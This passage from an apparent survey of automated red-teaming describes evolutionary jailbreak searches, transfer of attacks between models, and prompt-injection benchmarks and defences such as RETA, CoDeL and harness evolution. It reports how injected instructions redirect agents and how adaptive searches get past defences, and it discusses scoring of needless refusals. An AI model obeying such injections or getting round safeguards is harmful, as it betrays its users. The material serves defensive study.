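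The trivia experiment by Samvelyan and colleagues and the travel-planning experiment by Lee and colleagues both compared methods using equal numbers of candidates. In both, revising earlier candidates worked better than starting afresh each time, but neither experiment isolates the effect of islands.

To measure that effect, a researcher would run four searches with the same number of evaluations each: independent samples, one evolving population, several isolated islands, and the same islands with migration. Comparing the first and second would measure the value of inheritance, the second and third the value of separation, and the third and fourth the value of migration. For prompts, a judge not used in any of the searches should score all the final results, since each search may have exploited different mistakes in the original judge.

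## What archive searches reveal about models and agents

A tester can use the finished archive of a search to diagnose the target model's weaknesses. If the trivia grid fills with hard questions in every chemistry cell and few elsewhere, the model probably knows little chemistry. But a cell's score shows only that the model failed on the stored prompt. To draw conclusions about the model from a cell, the tester also needs to know how often the prompt works and how thoroughly the search tried that kind of prompt.

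### Failing cells, safe cells and empty cells

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, mapped three models on a grid of 625 cells. The grid's axes were two features of a prompt's phrasing, which a language model scored from 0 to 1. Two other models judged how harmful each reply was, and a cell counted as failing if its best prompt scored above 0.5. Each search used 15,000 queries.

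| Target | Failing cells | Filled but not failing | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 370 | 24 | 231 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 146 | 81 | 398 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 452 | 173 |

The 452 filled cells for GPT-5 Mini are evidence of robustness, because the search tried at least one prompt of each kind and found no failure. The 173 empty cells are not evidence of robustness, because MAP-Elites can leave a cell empty even when a prompt could fill it. On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites filled 227 cells, while a competing method, in which a language model keeps revising a prompt in response to the target's replies, filled 395 with the same number of queries. At least 168 of the cells that MAP-Elites left empty could therefore hold a prompt. The competing method found failures in only 73 cells, half as many as MAP-Elites, so filling more of the grid did not make it better at finding weaknesses.

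GPT-5 Mini's highest score was exactly 0.50 with every method, even random prompts. This ceiling probably comes from the scoring formula. It appears to give equal weight to the judges' yes-or-no votes and their stated probabilities, so a reply that neither judge votes unsafe cannot score above 0.5. If so, the model's average of 0.47 does not mean that its replies were moderately harmful.

Archives for the same model can also differ from run to run. Munshi and colleagues ran a smaller search of 3,000 queries three times on each of five other models. The number of failing cells was 95 ± 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 146 ± 77 for Mistral Large 3, so one archive would have been enough to estimate the number for Haiku but not for Mistral.

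Even a filled cell can look safe because the search was weak. *T-MAP* tested an agent running GPT-5 Mini with five sets of software tools, including email and code execution. Its grid had 64 combinations of risk and style. The judge recorded whether the agent refused, tried but hit an error, did part of the harmful task, or completed it. The table shows results for the best prompt in each cell, averaged over the five sets of tools.

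| Method | Refused | Error or partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell, no search | 87.8% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Evolution without analysis of the agent's actions | 23.1% | 44.4% | 32.5% |
| T-MAP | 12.5% | 29.7% | 57.8% |

With the code-execution tools, the agent refused all 64 prompts written without a search. T-MAP then tried 300 prompts and, for 56% of the same cells, found one that led the agent to complete a harmful action. A tester who had stopped after the first 64 would have found no failures. The sandbox lacked the permission checks and user confirmations that real products often have, so these rates do not estimate how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

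### A small search with a rule-based judge

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) compared the archives of four models. The grid had 216 cells, one for each combination of six attack strategies, six text encodings and six length ranges. Each search ran for 30 generations of 30 prompts, or about 900 prompts in total, except the one on Devstral Small 2, a coding model without dedicated safety training, which ran for 20.

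All six strategies succeeded against Devstral, two against GPT-4o mini, a different pair against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer could use such differences to decide what to examine first, but the experiment is too limited to rank the models, which are well behind current ones.

One problem is the scoring. A program looked for typical refusal phrases and gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous reply and 1 for compliance. Mitra checked 50 replies by hand and estimated that the program misclassified about 12%. The paper also reports scores of 0.8, which its description of the scoring rule does not explain. Every prompt contained the same generic placeholder in place of a specific harmful request, so a "successful" reply did not necessarily contain anything dangerous.

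Claude's best score was 0.4 for every strategy, and an evolutionary search cannot select among strategies that score the same. The result could mean that Claude was robust to these attacks, or that the scoring was too coarse to detect progress. Mitra therefore does not claim that a larger search would also fail.

The searches filled only 36 of the 216 cells, and coverage stopped rising after about 20 generations. Mitra takes this as a sign that the budget was sufficient. Coverage may instead have stopped rising because the other cells were unreachable. There are exactly 36 combinations of strategy and encoding, and each may have produced prompts of roughly one length, in which case the 180 empty cells would not be evidence about any of the models.

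### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra's next study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), searched for failures in four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. It used a larger search budget than the earlier study and a language model as judge. The searches started from 400 specific requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, and sorted prompts into 288 cells by strategy, encoding and category of harm. Each search ran for 200 generations of 50 prompts, and Mitra repeated it three times per model with different random seeds.

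A prompt counted as successful if the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the reply as both harmful and not a refusal. The table gives the share of successful prompts in the final archives, with the standard deviation over the three runs. The last column shows how often the original requests succeeded without search.

| Model | Parameters | Harmful replies | All replies except refusals | Harmful replies without search |
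|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 68.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12.3% ± 4.2 | 33.9% | 4.6% |

The first version of the paper reported the rates in the fourth column as attack success rates: 45.5% for Gemma 2, 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4. In November 2026, Mitra revised the paper so that an attack also had to produce harmful content to count as a success. All four success rates fell by more than half, but Gemma 3 remained the most vulnerable and Gemma 4 the least.

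Gemma 3 had a higher success rate in each of its three runs than Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 had in any of theirs. Even this complete separation is weak statistical evidence with only three runs per model. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those separate the highest three from the lowest three, so two models that did not differ would be separated this completely 10% of the time. The original requests, tested without a search, show the same pattern, which makes a real difference more likely.

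The cause is harder to establish. The models differ in size as well as generation, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images. Mitra suggests that adding image input may have disrupted the earlier safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and had the lowest success rate. The result could also be due to changes in the training data or method, or to a more capable model giving more useful answers to harmful requests.

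The archives are more informative by category. The table shows success rates for five of the seven categories.

| Category | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0% |
| Harassment | 5.6% | 0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |

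Gemma 4 has a large weakness in misinformation that its low overall rate doesn't show. The totals also don't show that nearly all of the increase from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 came from misinformation and cybercrime.

Some of these averages combine very different results from separate runs. Gemma 4's copyright rate averaged 25%, but it was 2.8% (1 of 36 cells) in each of two runs and 69.4% (25 of 36) in the third. The search can reuse a request in other cells, so the third run may have found one request that the model readily answered and spread it through the category. Judge error adds to the uncertainty, since a larger model confirmed only 5 of 10 copyright successes that Mitra rechecked, compared with 18 of 21 for cybercrime.

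### Replaying an old archive on a new model

If a developer had fixed the weaknesses in one generation of a model, prompts from that generation's archive should stop working on the next. Mitra tested this by sending each model's archive to the other three models. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the prompts produced harmful replies, and the rate was lowest on Gemma 4, at 1.4% to 2.8%.

Prompts from newer models also mostly failed on older ones, so Mitra treats the low rates as only weak evidence that Google had made lasting fixes to the old weaknesses. Prompts evolved on other generations succeeded on Gemma 3 at most 6.7% of the time, while the original HarmBench requests, sent without a search, succeeded 11.3% of the time. On Gemma 4, the corresponding figures are 2.8% and 4.6%. Evolving a prompt on another generation thus gave no visible advantage on these two models. The comparison is approximate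 because the archives and the original test set contain different mixes of categories.

An old archive is therefore a poor safety test for a new model. Testing Gemma 3 only with prompts evolved on Gemma 2 would have given a success rate of about 5%, whereas a new search reached 33.7%.

The result depends heavily on the definition of success. Gemma 3 did not refuse between 44% and 46% of the replayed prompts, but few of its replies were harmful. If every reply except a refusal counted as a success, the prompts would appear to carry over well.

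### How often prompts work on other models

Rainbow Teaming (2024) found much more transfer. Samvelyan and colleagues evolved archives against four models, then tried each archive's prompts on the other three and on GPT-4o. They generated four replies per prompt and counted a prompt as successful if Llama Guard marked any reply unsafe.

| Archive evolved against | Success on that model | Average on the other four | Range |
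|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 59% | 48–67% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 90% | 65% | 36–82% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 22% | 1–65% |
| Vicuna 7B | 93% | 38% | 3–93% |

On average, about half of the original success rate carried over to other models. But the rate ranged from 1% for Mistral prompts on Llama 2 to 93% for Vicuna prompts on Mistral, so the average is of little use for predicting a particular case. Only 3% of Vicuna prompts worked on Llama 2-chat, even though Vicuna is a modified version of Llama 2.

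Prompts usually transferred better from safer models to less safe ones than the other way around. Later experiments with prompt injections found the same pattern on newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked agents based on 13 models. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5.

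*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports a similar gap. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

Selection explains at least part of this asymmetry. An attack that breaks a robust model will probably break a weaker one too, but the reverse may not hold. Competitors could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which may have raised the transfer rates in the competition.

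How well an attack transfers depends on the target model as well as the source model. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes an evolutionary search on an open model, followed by a test of 40 of the resulting attacks on closed models. Claude Opus fully refused 26 and Claude Sonnet 25, while the OpenAI and Google models each fully refused at most four.

A transfer test should also rerun the prompt on the model where it was found. Dziemian and colleagues did this, and many attacks failed when repeated on the same model. At least half of those on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again. If a prompt works only 60% of the time on its original model, a 50% success rate on another model is only a small drop.

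### What predicts transfer

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied how jailbreaks transfer between 20 open models, using 10,329 fixed attack prompts. They sampled ten replies from each model to each prompt, and a judge scored every reply from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on the source model was the average of its ten scores. The prompt counted as successful on another model if at least one of its ten replies there scored 0.5 or higher.

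The researchers measured how similar two models were by comparing their internal representations of 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest representations in each model, then calculated how much the two sets overlapped. Strong prompts were more likely to transfer, and strength predicted transfer better when the models were more alike. No very similar pair had weak transfer, but transfer between dissimilar models varied widely. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions made the two more similar and increased transfer, which suggests that similarity helps cause it.

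Models trained on the same data can be vulnerable to different prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models. They took 75 base models, three from separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, and safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders. They then measured how often each model answered 3,212 attack prompts without refusing.

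| What two models share | Correlation of their results | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Reliable" here means the prompt avoided a refusal at least nine times in ten. Most of the drop came from changing the pretraining run, and also changing the data added little. Data mattered more for overall failure rates, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

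Rankings of attack methods were less stable than individual prompts. The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the same in 67% of model pairs after a repeat of the safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. An archive's list of the most serious weaknesses may therefore apply more to one training run than to a model family.

The models had at most one billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for large ones. Chang and colleagues counted any reply that was not a refusal, harmful or not, which probably helps explain why their transfer rates are so much higher than the harmful transfer rates for Gemma. Their prompts also came from public test sets, while Mitra's had evolved to suit one model.

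### Scoring needless refusal in agents

An agent that refused every request would pass all the tests described so far. Pai, Shah and Patel (2026) address this in *NAAMSE* by testing agents with harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Their system starts from about 128,000 attack prompts and 50,000 harmless prompts, grouped by meaning into a tree of clusters instead of a fixed grid.

The score determines the program's next step. Below 50, it moves to a different cluster. From 50 up to 80, it tries similar prompts, and from 80 up to 100, it mutates the current one. At 100, it moves on so it does not keep refining a weakness it has already found.

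For a harmful request, the score is

s = R + H · (1 + p/10)

limited to the range from 0 to 100. R measures cooperation, from 25 for a full refusal to 75 for full acceptance. H ranges from −20 for a harmless reply to 30 for a harmful one, and p is 1 if the reply reveals personal data and 0 otherwise. For a harmless request, the program uses a different scale for R and H and subtracts the total from 100. A high score always means a failure.

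| Request | Agent's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | 25 − 20 = 5 |
| Harmful | Cooperates, but says nothing harmful | 75 − 20 = 55 |
| Harmful | Complies fully with harmful content | 75 + 30, limited to 100 |
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | Refuses | 100 − (10 + 10) = 80 |
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | Answers helpfully | 100 − (90 + 10) = 0 |

Pai and colleagues checked the scoring with two artificial agents. The agent that always refused scored 4.5 on harmful requests and 79.9 on harmless ones, while the agent that always tried to comply scored 69.1 and 7.7. A tester should keep the two scores separate, because averaging them gives about 42 for the first agent and 38 for the second, which makes these opposite agents look almost equally good.

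The researchers also tested whether the search needs both mutation and exploration (choosing other prompts from the collection). The table gives the average score on harmful requests over ten steps.

| Target | Judge | Full system | Exploration only | Mutation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8 | 42.9 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.5 122B | 61.8 | 40.2 | 19.8 |
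| Qwen3.5 122B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.6 | 13.9 | 3.5 |

The full system scored highest in all three comparisons, but each figure comes from a single run of only ten steps. Exploration alone did better than mutation alone in two comparisons and worse in the third, so it is unclear which contributes more.

The averages are also a poor measure of harm. In the mutation-only run where Gemini judged itself, six of the ten scores were about 53, close to the 55 that the formula gives a cooperative but harmless reply. Counting the most serious failures is more informative. In that comparison, the full system scored 100 three times, exploration alone did so once, and mutation alone never did.

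NAAMSE can communicate with agents that use tools and hold longer conversations, but its reported scores depend on what an agent writes. Pai and colleagues leave attacks through tool calls to future work. T-MAP's results are more direct evidence about agents' actions, but its scoring does not penalize agents for refusing harmless requests.

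## Testing and training defences with adaptive search

Developers can use the prompts that break a model both to test a fix and to train the model to resist them. Both uses can mislead if the prompts stay the same while the model changes. In Mitra's experiments, Gemma 3 looked nearly seven times safer against an old archive than against a new search.

### Why a fixed list overstates a defence

A fixed test list contains prompts that worked on some earlier system. The developer has often seen those prompts, or similar ones, while building the defence, so the defence can pass by recognising them. An adaptive evaluation instead runs a search against the defended model and can use each failed attempt to decide what to change next.

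The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting past a defence, a test with one prompt per case will give a success rate of about 2%, while a search with 200 attempts per case will succeed in about 98% of cases, even if it doesn't use the results of failed attempts to choose later prompts.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

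*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive tests for prompt injection. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated messages, bank accounts, office files and travel bookings, some of which contain planted instructions. The fixed test had 420 cases with ready-made injections, and the adaptive test ran six search methods on 40 cases. The table shows the highest success rate of any injection method against each defence, with Qwen3 4B as the agent's model.

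| Defence | How it works | Fixed test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | Marks retrieved text as data | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test instruction | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| PromptGuard | Screens the text with a classifier | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Surrounds the text with reminders of the task | 25.5% | 27.5% |
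| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard | Screens the text with a classifier | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 4.5% | 25.0% |

Averaged over the seven defences, the highest rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 11.5 points.

Some of this gap doesn't come from adapting to a defence. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because the undefended agent already failed on them, and the rate for that agent also rose by 11 points. But a harder set of cases can't explain the 44-point rise for PIGuard. PIGuard did far better than Prompt Sandwiching on the fixed test but worse on the adaptive one, so a developer who relied on the fixed results could easily have picked the wrong defence.

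### Checking actions against the user's request

Most of these defences look for signs of an injection in the retrieved text or in the agent's reaction to it, but the attacker can keep rewording that text. The attacker cannot change the user's request, so He and colleagues built their own defence, RETA, around it.

A user might ask an agent to summarise hotel reviews, one of which contains an instruction to add an event to the user's calendar. Adding an event is not part of summarising reviews, however the instruction is worded. RETA trains the agent to write a short check before it acts. In the check, the agent identifies anything in the latest data meant to redirect it, and determines whether its planned action follows from the user's request alone.

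A separate attacker model, trained against an undefended agent, generates the training examples. Rewarding this attacker only for success worked poorly in a pilot experiment, where its injections converged on two templates. Training a defender on these injections and older attacks lowered the average success rate of unfamiliar injections from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one unfamiliar family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

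RETA therefore also rewards the attacker for variety, which the program measures in four steps:

1. A language model summarises the strategy behind a new injection.
2. The program compares the summary with a dictionary of 32 basic strategies and finds the few that best reconstruct it.
3. A judge rates how fully those strategies explain the injection, with a score E from 1 to 5.
4. The attacker receives a variety reward of 1 − (E − 1)/4.

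An injection earns a variety reward of 0 if the dictionary fully explains it and 1 if the dictionary does not explain it at all. Every 50 training steps, the program relearns the dictionary and includes successful strategies that had scored 1 or 2. A new strategy therefore earns less once the attacker has used it for a while. Comparing strategies could also show that two differently worded prompts use the same trick.

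The direct evidence for this variety reward is modest. He and colleagues trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase and tested it on an unfamiliar family of injections. The injections' success rate rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last without the reward, and fell from 50% to 20% with it. Much of that fall reflects the higher starting rate, and the final rates differed by only five percentage points.

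In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the defender on every successful injection from the first stage. The defender earns separate rewards for not carrying out the injected task and for completing the user's task, and a smaller reward for the quality of its written check. The training tasks involve shopping, GitHub and daily life, so they do not overlap with the AgentDojo tasks used for testing.

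The table shows averages over the six adaptive tests, along with the share of user tasks that the agent completed.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Meta SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | RETA | 2.92% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 14.2% | 47.1% | 48.5% |
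| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.00% | 47.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RETA | 3.75% | 49.2% | 45.4% |

Each test used the same 40 cases, so one case changes a single test's attack success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Over all six tests with Qwen, 7 of 240 attacks succeeded against RETA and 30 of 240 against Meta SecAlign. With Llama, the counts were 9 and 12, a difference too small to show that RETA is better.

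The hardest test for RETA with Qwen was an evolutionary search that gives each of two islands its own archive. The search succeeded in 3 of the 40 cases, with up to 200 attempts per case. When He and colleagues trained the defender only on older, fixed attacks, the same search succeeded in 20 cases. Training on the new attacks without the rest of the method reduced the number to 7, so better training examples probably account for most of the improvement.

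RETA is less useful mainly in comparison with Meta SecAlign. With Qwen under attack, Meta SecAlign completed 69.2% of the users' tasks and RETA completed 55.8%. Without an attack, RETA completed one fewer of the 97 tasks than the undefended agent with Qwen, and three fewer with Llama. The written checks also made runs take 2.1 to 2.7 times as long in every group of tasks.

He and colleagues found two recurring faults in the remaining failures. Sometimes the agent correctly described an instruction as untrusted but still carried it out. In other cases it rejected information that the user's task required, such as a detail in a document the user had told it to consult. They suggest rewarding individual steps in future versions, because the current rewards for security and task completion depend only on the final outcome.

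### Retraining on an archive

An archive can provide training examples without a separately trained attacker. In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 archives and kept the other 300 prompts for testing.

| Test, as judged by GPT-4 | Before retraining | After retraining |
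|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out prompts | 92% | 0.3% |
| New search against the current model | 92% | 39% |

Retraining had little effect on general ability. Scores fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on school mathematics problems and from 41.2% to 40.5% on a broad knowledge test. A measure of helpfulness fell from 0.518 to 0.513.

The held-out prompts were new to the model, but they came from the same search method, used the same categories and had evolved against the same weaknesses as the training prompts. For example, a developer who corrects a model on 1,200 trivia questions that have an obvious but wrong answer should expect it to do better on 300 more of that kind. A new search can still find other kinds of question the model gets wrong, such as those phrased in the negative.

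The two rates after retraining also measure different things. The 0.3% is the share of old, held-out prompts that still worked, while the 39% is the share of cells that ended with a working prompt after the search had tried hundreds of rewrites per cell. The fall from 92% to 39% is the fairest measure of the improvement, because the same search produced both figures. Retraining made the model much harder to break, but far less so than the result on held-out prompts suggested.

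Samvelyan and colleagues expected alternating between searching and retraining to help further. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, tried this with models that accept both images and text. In each of three rounds, their program evolved 20 prompts against the current model, added the successful ones to a growing archive and retrained the model on a mixture of the archive and harmless conversations.

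Attacks on Qwen3-VL 8B from sources outside the training data succeeded 20.9% of the time before training, 7.7% after training on a fixed set of attacks and 2.5% after the three rounds. Neither trained version refused any of the harmless test requests. The percentages appear to come from roughly 80 attack prompts, so the three rounds stopped only about four more attacks than fixed training did. An older model, LLaVA 1.5 7B, remained vulnerable to one source outside the training data, whose attacks succeeded 39.5% of the time after fixed training and 34.2% after the three rounds.

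The harmless conversations are there to stop the model from learning to refuse everything. That risk increases when developers combine defences. Adding a defensive instruction to the model trained on fixed attacks made it refuse 40% of harmless requests, compared with 7.5% for the model trained in rounds.

### Improving attacks and defences in turn

In co-evolution, two populations or systems adapt to each other, so that progress on one side changes what counts as success on the other. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) applied this to prompt injection. In each round, a search looks for injections that the current agent still obeys, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent on those failures. The next search has to find injections that work on the updated agent.

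In each round, the search tries 15 injections per task, proposed by a language model. It favours approaches that have already succeeded, especially those whose effects appeared only after several normal-looking steps, but still tries neglected ones. Delayed effects matter because a defence that looks for a sudden change in behaviour may miss them.

The agent earns separate scores for rejecting the injection and for advancing the user's task. A quarter of its training prompts contain no injection. Training without the task score lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 83.1% to 49.2% and raised the attack success rate from 4.2% to 11.9%. Learning to carry on with the task apparently helped the agent resist attacks.

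With Qwen2.5 7B on AgentDojo, CoDeL training reduced the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%. The share of tasks completed without an attack rose from 63.2% to 77.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate fell from 18.9% to 5.1%. Three other defences had lower rates with Llama, between 1.7% and 3.4%, but the model completed at most 61% of tasks under attack with them, compared with about 80% with CoDeL.

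These rates come from prepared injections. On two test suites that adapt to the defence, attacks succeeded against CoDeL 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, two to three times as often as in the fixed test. Against Meta SecAlign, the best competing defence in that comparison, they succeeded 18.9% and 17.5% of the time. CoDeL therefore kept its lead under adaptive testing, but the fixed test had again underestimated the attack success rate.

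Yang and colleagues also retrained RETA on their own data as a comparison. Injections succeeded against it 11.9% of the time with Qwen2.5 7B and 10.2% with Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, He and colleagues had reported an average of 1.76% on fixed injections. The results do not contradict each other, since the two studies used different training data and test cases, but RETA's low rates may depend on the original setup.

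To separate the effects of the two sides, Yang and colleagues repeated the training with one side frozen. The table shows the success rate of the attacks used in training.

| What changes between rounds | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and agent | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Agent only | 40.4% | 0% |
| Attacks only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The agent trained on unchanging attacks learned to resist all of them, and most of the improvement came within three rounds. On the separate test set, attacks still succeeded against it 9.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the agent that faced changing attacks. The first agent had overfitted to its training attacks, so it resisted them better than injections in general. The last row shows that the search kept finding stronger attacks when the agent did not change.

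A complete run took about 14 hours on eight data-centre graphics processors, and the model that wrote the attacks cost about $20. Yang and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models might detect a delayed attack sooner, but might also be more likely to follow a plausible instruction.

### Evolving the software around the model

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change its harness, the software that controls the model's input, which tools it can use and which of its actions are carried out. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolved the harness and left the model unchanged. It used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 ordinary tasks and 560 attacked cases. The benchmark also presents each of the 28 injected goals as a legitimate user request, to check that the agent can still carry it out.

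The first stage evolves harnesses against the benchmark's own injections. One language model reads records of a harness's successes and failures, and another writes a modified version. The new version can become a parent only if it keeps at least 80% of the original's successes on each of the three measures of usefulness, which prevents the search from improving safety by making the agent useless.

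The program treats each measured rate as uncertain when it chooses a parent, so that small differences caused by luck do not decide which versions the search develops. If a harness succeeds in s of n cases, the program draws a random value from Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), which is centred near s/n and narrows as n grows. It then picks a parent from the Pareto front of the drawn values, which contains the harnesses that no other harness beats on every rate. For a harness that completes 28 of 60 tasks, the draws typically vary by about six percentage points, so a lead of one task often disappears.

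The second stage evolves new injections against the best harnesses. It keeps an injection only if the attack succeeds and the agent still completes the user's task; 82 injections met both conditions. The third stage evolves harnesses again, testing them against these injections as well.

With GPT-4o mini, the selected harness reduced successful attacks from 282 of the 560 cases (50.4%) to 17 (3.0%). The agent completed 219 of the 560 users' tasks under attack, up from 202, and 28 ordinary tasks, up from 27. It carried out 25 of the 28 legitimate requests, down from all 28. Several other defences blocked more attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with them. With one that stopped every attack, it completed only 53 users' tasks.

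Wang and colleagues reran the third stage from the same starting point without the 82 injections. Among harnesses at least as useful as the selected one on all three measures, the lowest number of successful attacks was 146 in the rerun and 17 in the original run. This criterion favours the original run, because the harness it produced sets the standard for usefulness. By a simpler count, the original run produced four useful harnesses that allowed at most 32 successful attacks, and the rerun produced one.

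The same number of injections written by fixed rules also led to a harness with a 3.0% attack success rate, but that harness was less useful. Some of the benefit therefore comes from having more attacks of any kind, and adaptive attacks seem to help mainly by preserving usefulness.

The method did less well on a broader safety benchmark with Qwen2.5 7B. Unsafe responses fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, and helpfulness fell from 54.8% to 48.3%.

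The 3.0% may be somewhat optimistic, because the search chose its harnesses using the same 560 cases behind that figure. Wang and colleagues also transferred harnesses to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B without further evolution. With one of them, 5 of the 560 benchmark attacks succeeded (0.9%), but so did 15 of the 82 evolved injections (18%). The harness search had already used those 82 injections, and they predate the final harnesses because the experiment ran only one round of feedback. A new search for attacks against this harness might well find more that succeed.

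### Cycling and lost progress

Alternating training can cycle between the same failures. Suppose a trivia model learns to answer questions phrased in the negative, so the search switches to questions with outdated answers. Retraining on those makes the model forget what it learned about negatives, and the search switches back. Each round fixes the failures it finds, but the model is no better after round four than after round two.

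The falling success rate in CoDeL's training cannot rule out cycling, because each figure covers only that round's attacks on that round's agent. Developers can check for cycling by testing each new version against the attacks from all earlier rounds. They also need to run a new search against the final version, because a model can resist every old attack and still have a new weakness.

Shi and colleagues keep old attacks in the training data through a growing archive, which makes forgetting less likely. Yang and colleagues instead penalise the agent for moving too far from its previous version. This limits how much it can forget in one round, though small losses could still add up over many rounds.

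Another remedy is to keep old versions of the defence. Wang and colleagues compared their tree search with a single line of harnesses, each built on the one before, using the benchmark's fixed attacks. In the single line, the attack success rate fell to 28.0% at its lowest but was back up to 44.1% by the last harness. The tree search, which could return to an earlier harness after a bad change, reached 9.3% with the same number of new versions. A co-evolving defence can lose progress in the same way as the single line, although that loss was not a cycle because the attacks were fixed.

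An attacker can also overfit to the defender it trains against, learning only the quirks of that model, which makes its attacks poor training material for the next one. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (*GPT-Red*, 2026) addressed this by training one attacker against a varied group of defenders that were all learning at the same time. Both sides used reinforcement learning instead of evolutionary search. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and for finishing their original task, and automatic checks rejected attacks that a real outsider could not have carried out.

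OpenAI used the resulting attacker to train GPT-5.6, and had used weaker predecessors to train each production model since GPT-5.2. The training run was on the scale of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs, so co-evolution is no longer limited to small research models. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved" and plan to keep training stronger attackers and defenders.

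## Dual-use risks and how researchers handle them

Research is dual-use if it can help both attackers and defenders. Publishing a prompt-search method may help people attack models that are in use, because even the best-trained defences still fail against some new searches. How much it helps them depends on whether the researchers release the general algorithm, working code, the scoring setup or the finished archive of prompts.

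### What an attacker gains from each kind of release

Publishing the algorithm adds almost no risk because it is already public. Mouret and Clune described MAP-Elites in 2015, and its main loop takes about a dozen lines. Samvelyan and colleagues published pseudocode for their own version in 2024.

Working code saves an attacker from having to connect the models, handle errors and store the results. Writing it might take a competent programmer a few days, or less with a coding model. Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve already include most of this code for ordinary tasks.

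The scoring setup can be worth more, since a search with a poor judge fills up with false successes. But an attacker with a single goal can read the few best replies, whereas a tester has to score thousands automatically. General-purpose judges such as Llama Guard are also already public. A detailed marking scheme for a dangerous subject is riskier to publish, because a judge needs a description of a correct answer to grade how useful a reply is, and that description could give away part of the answer.

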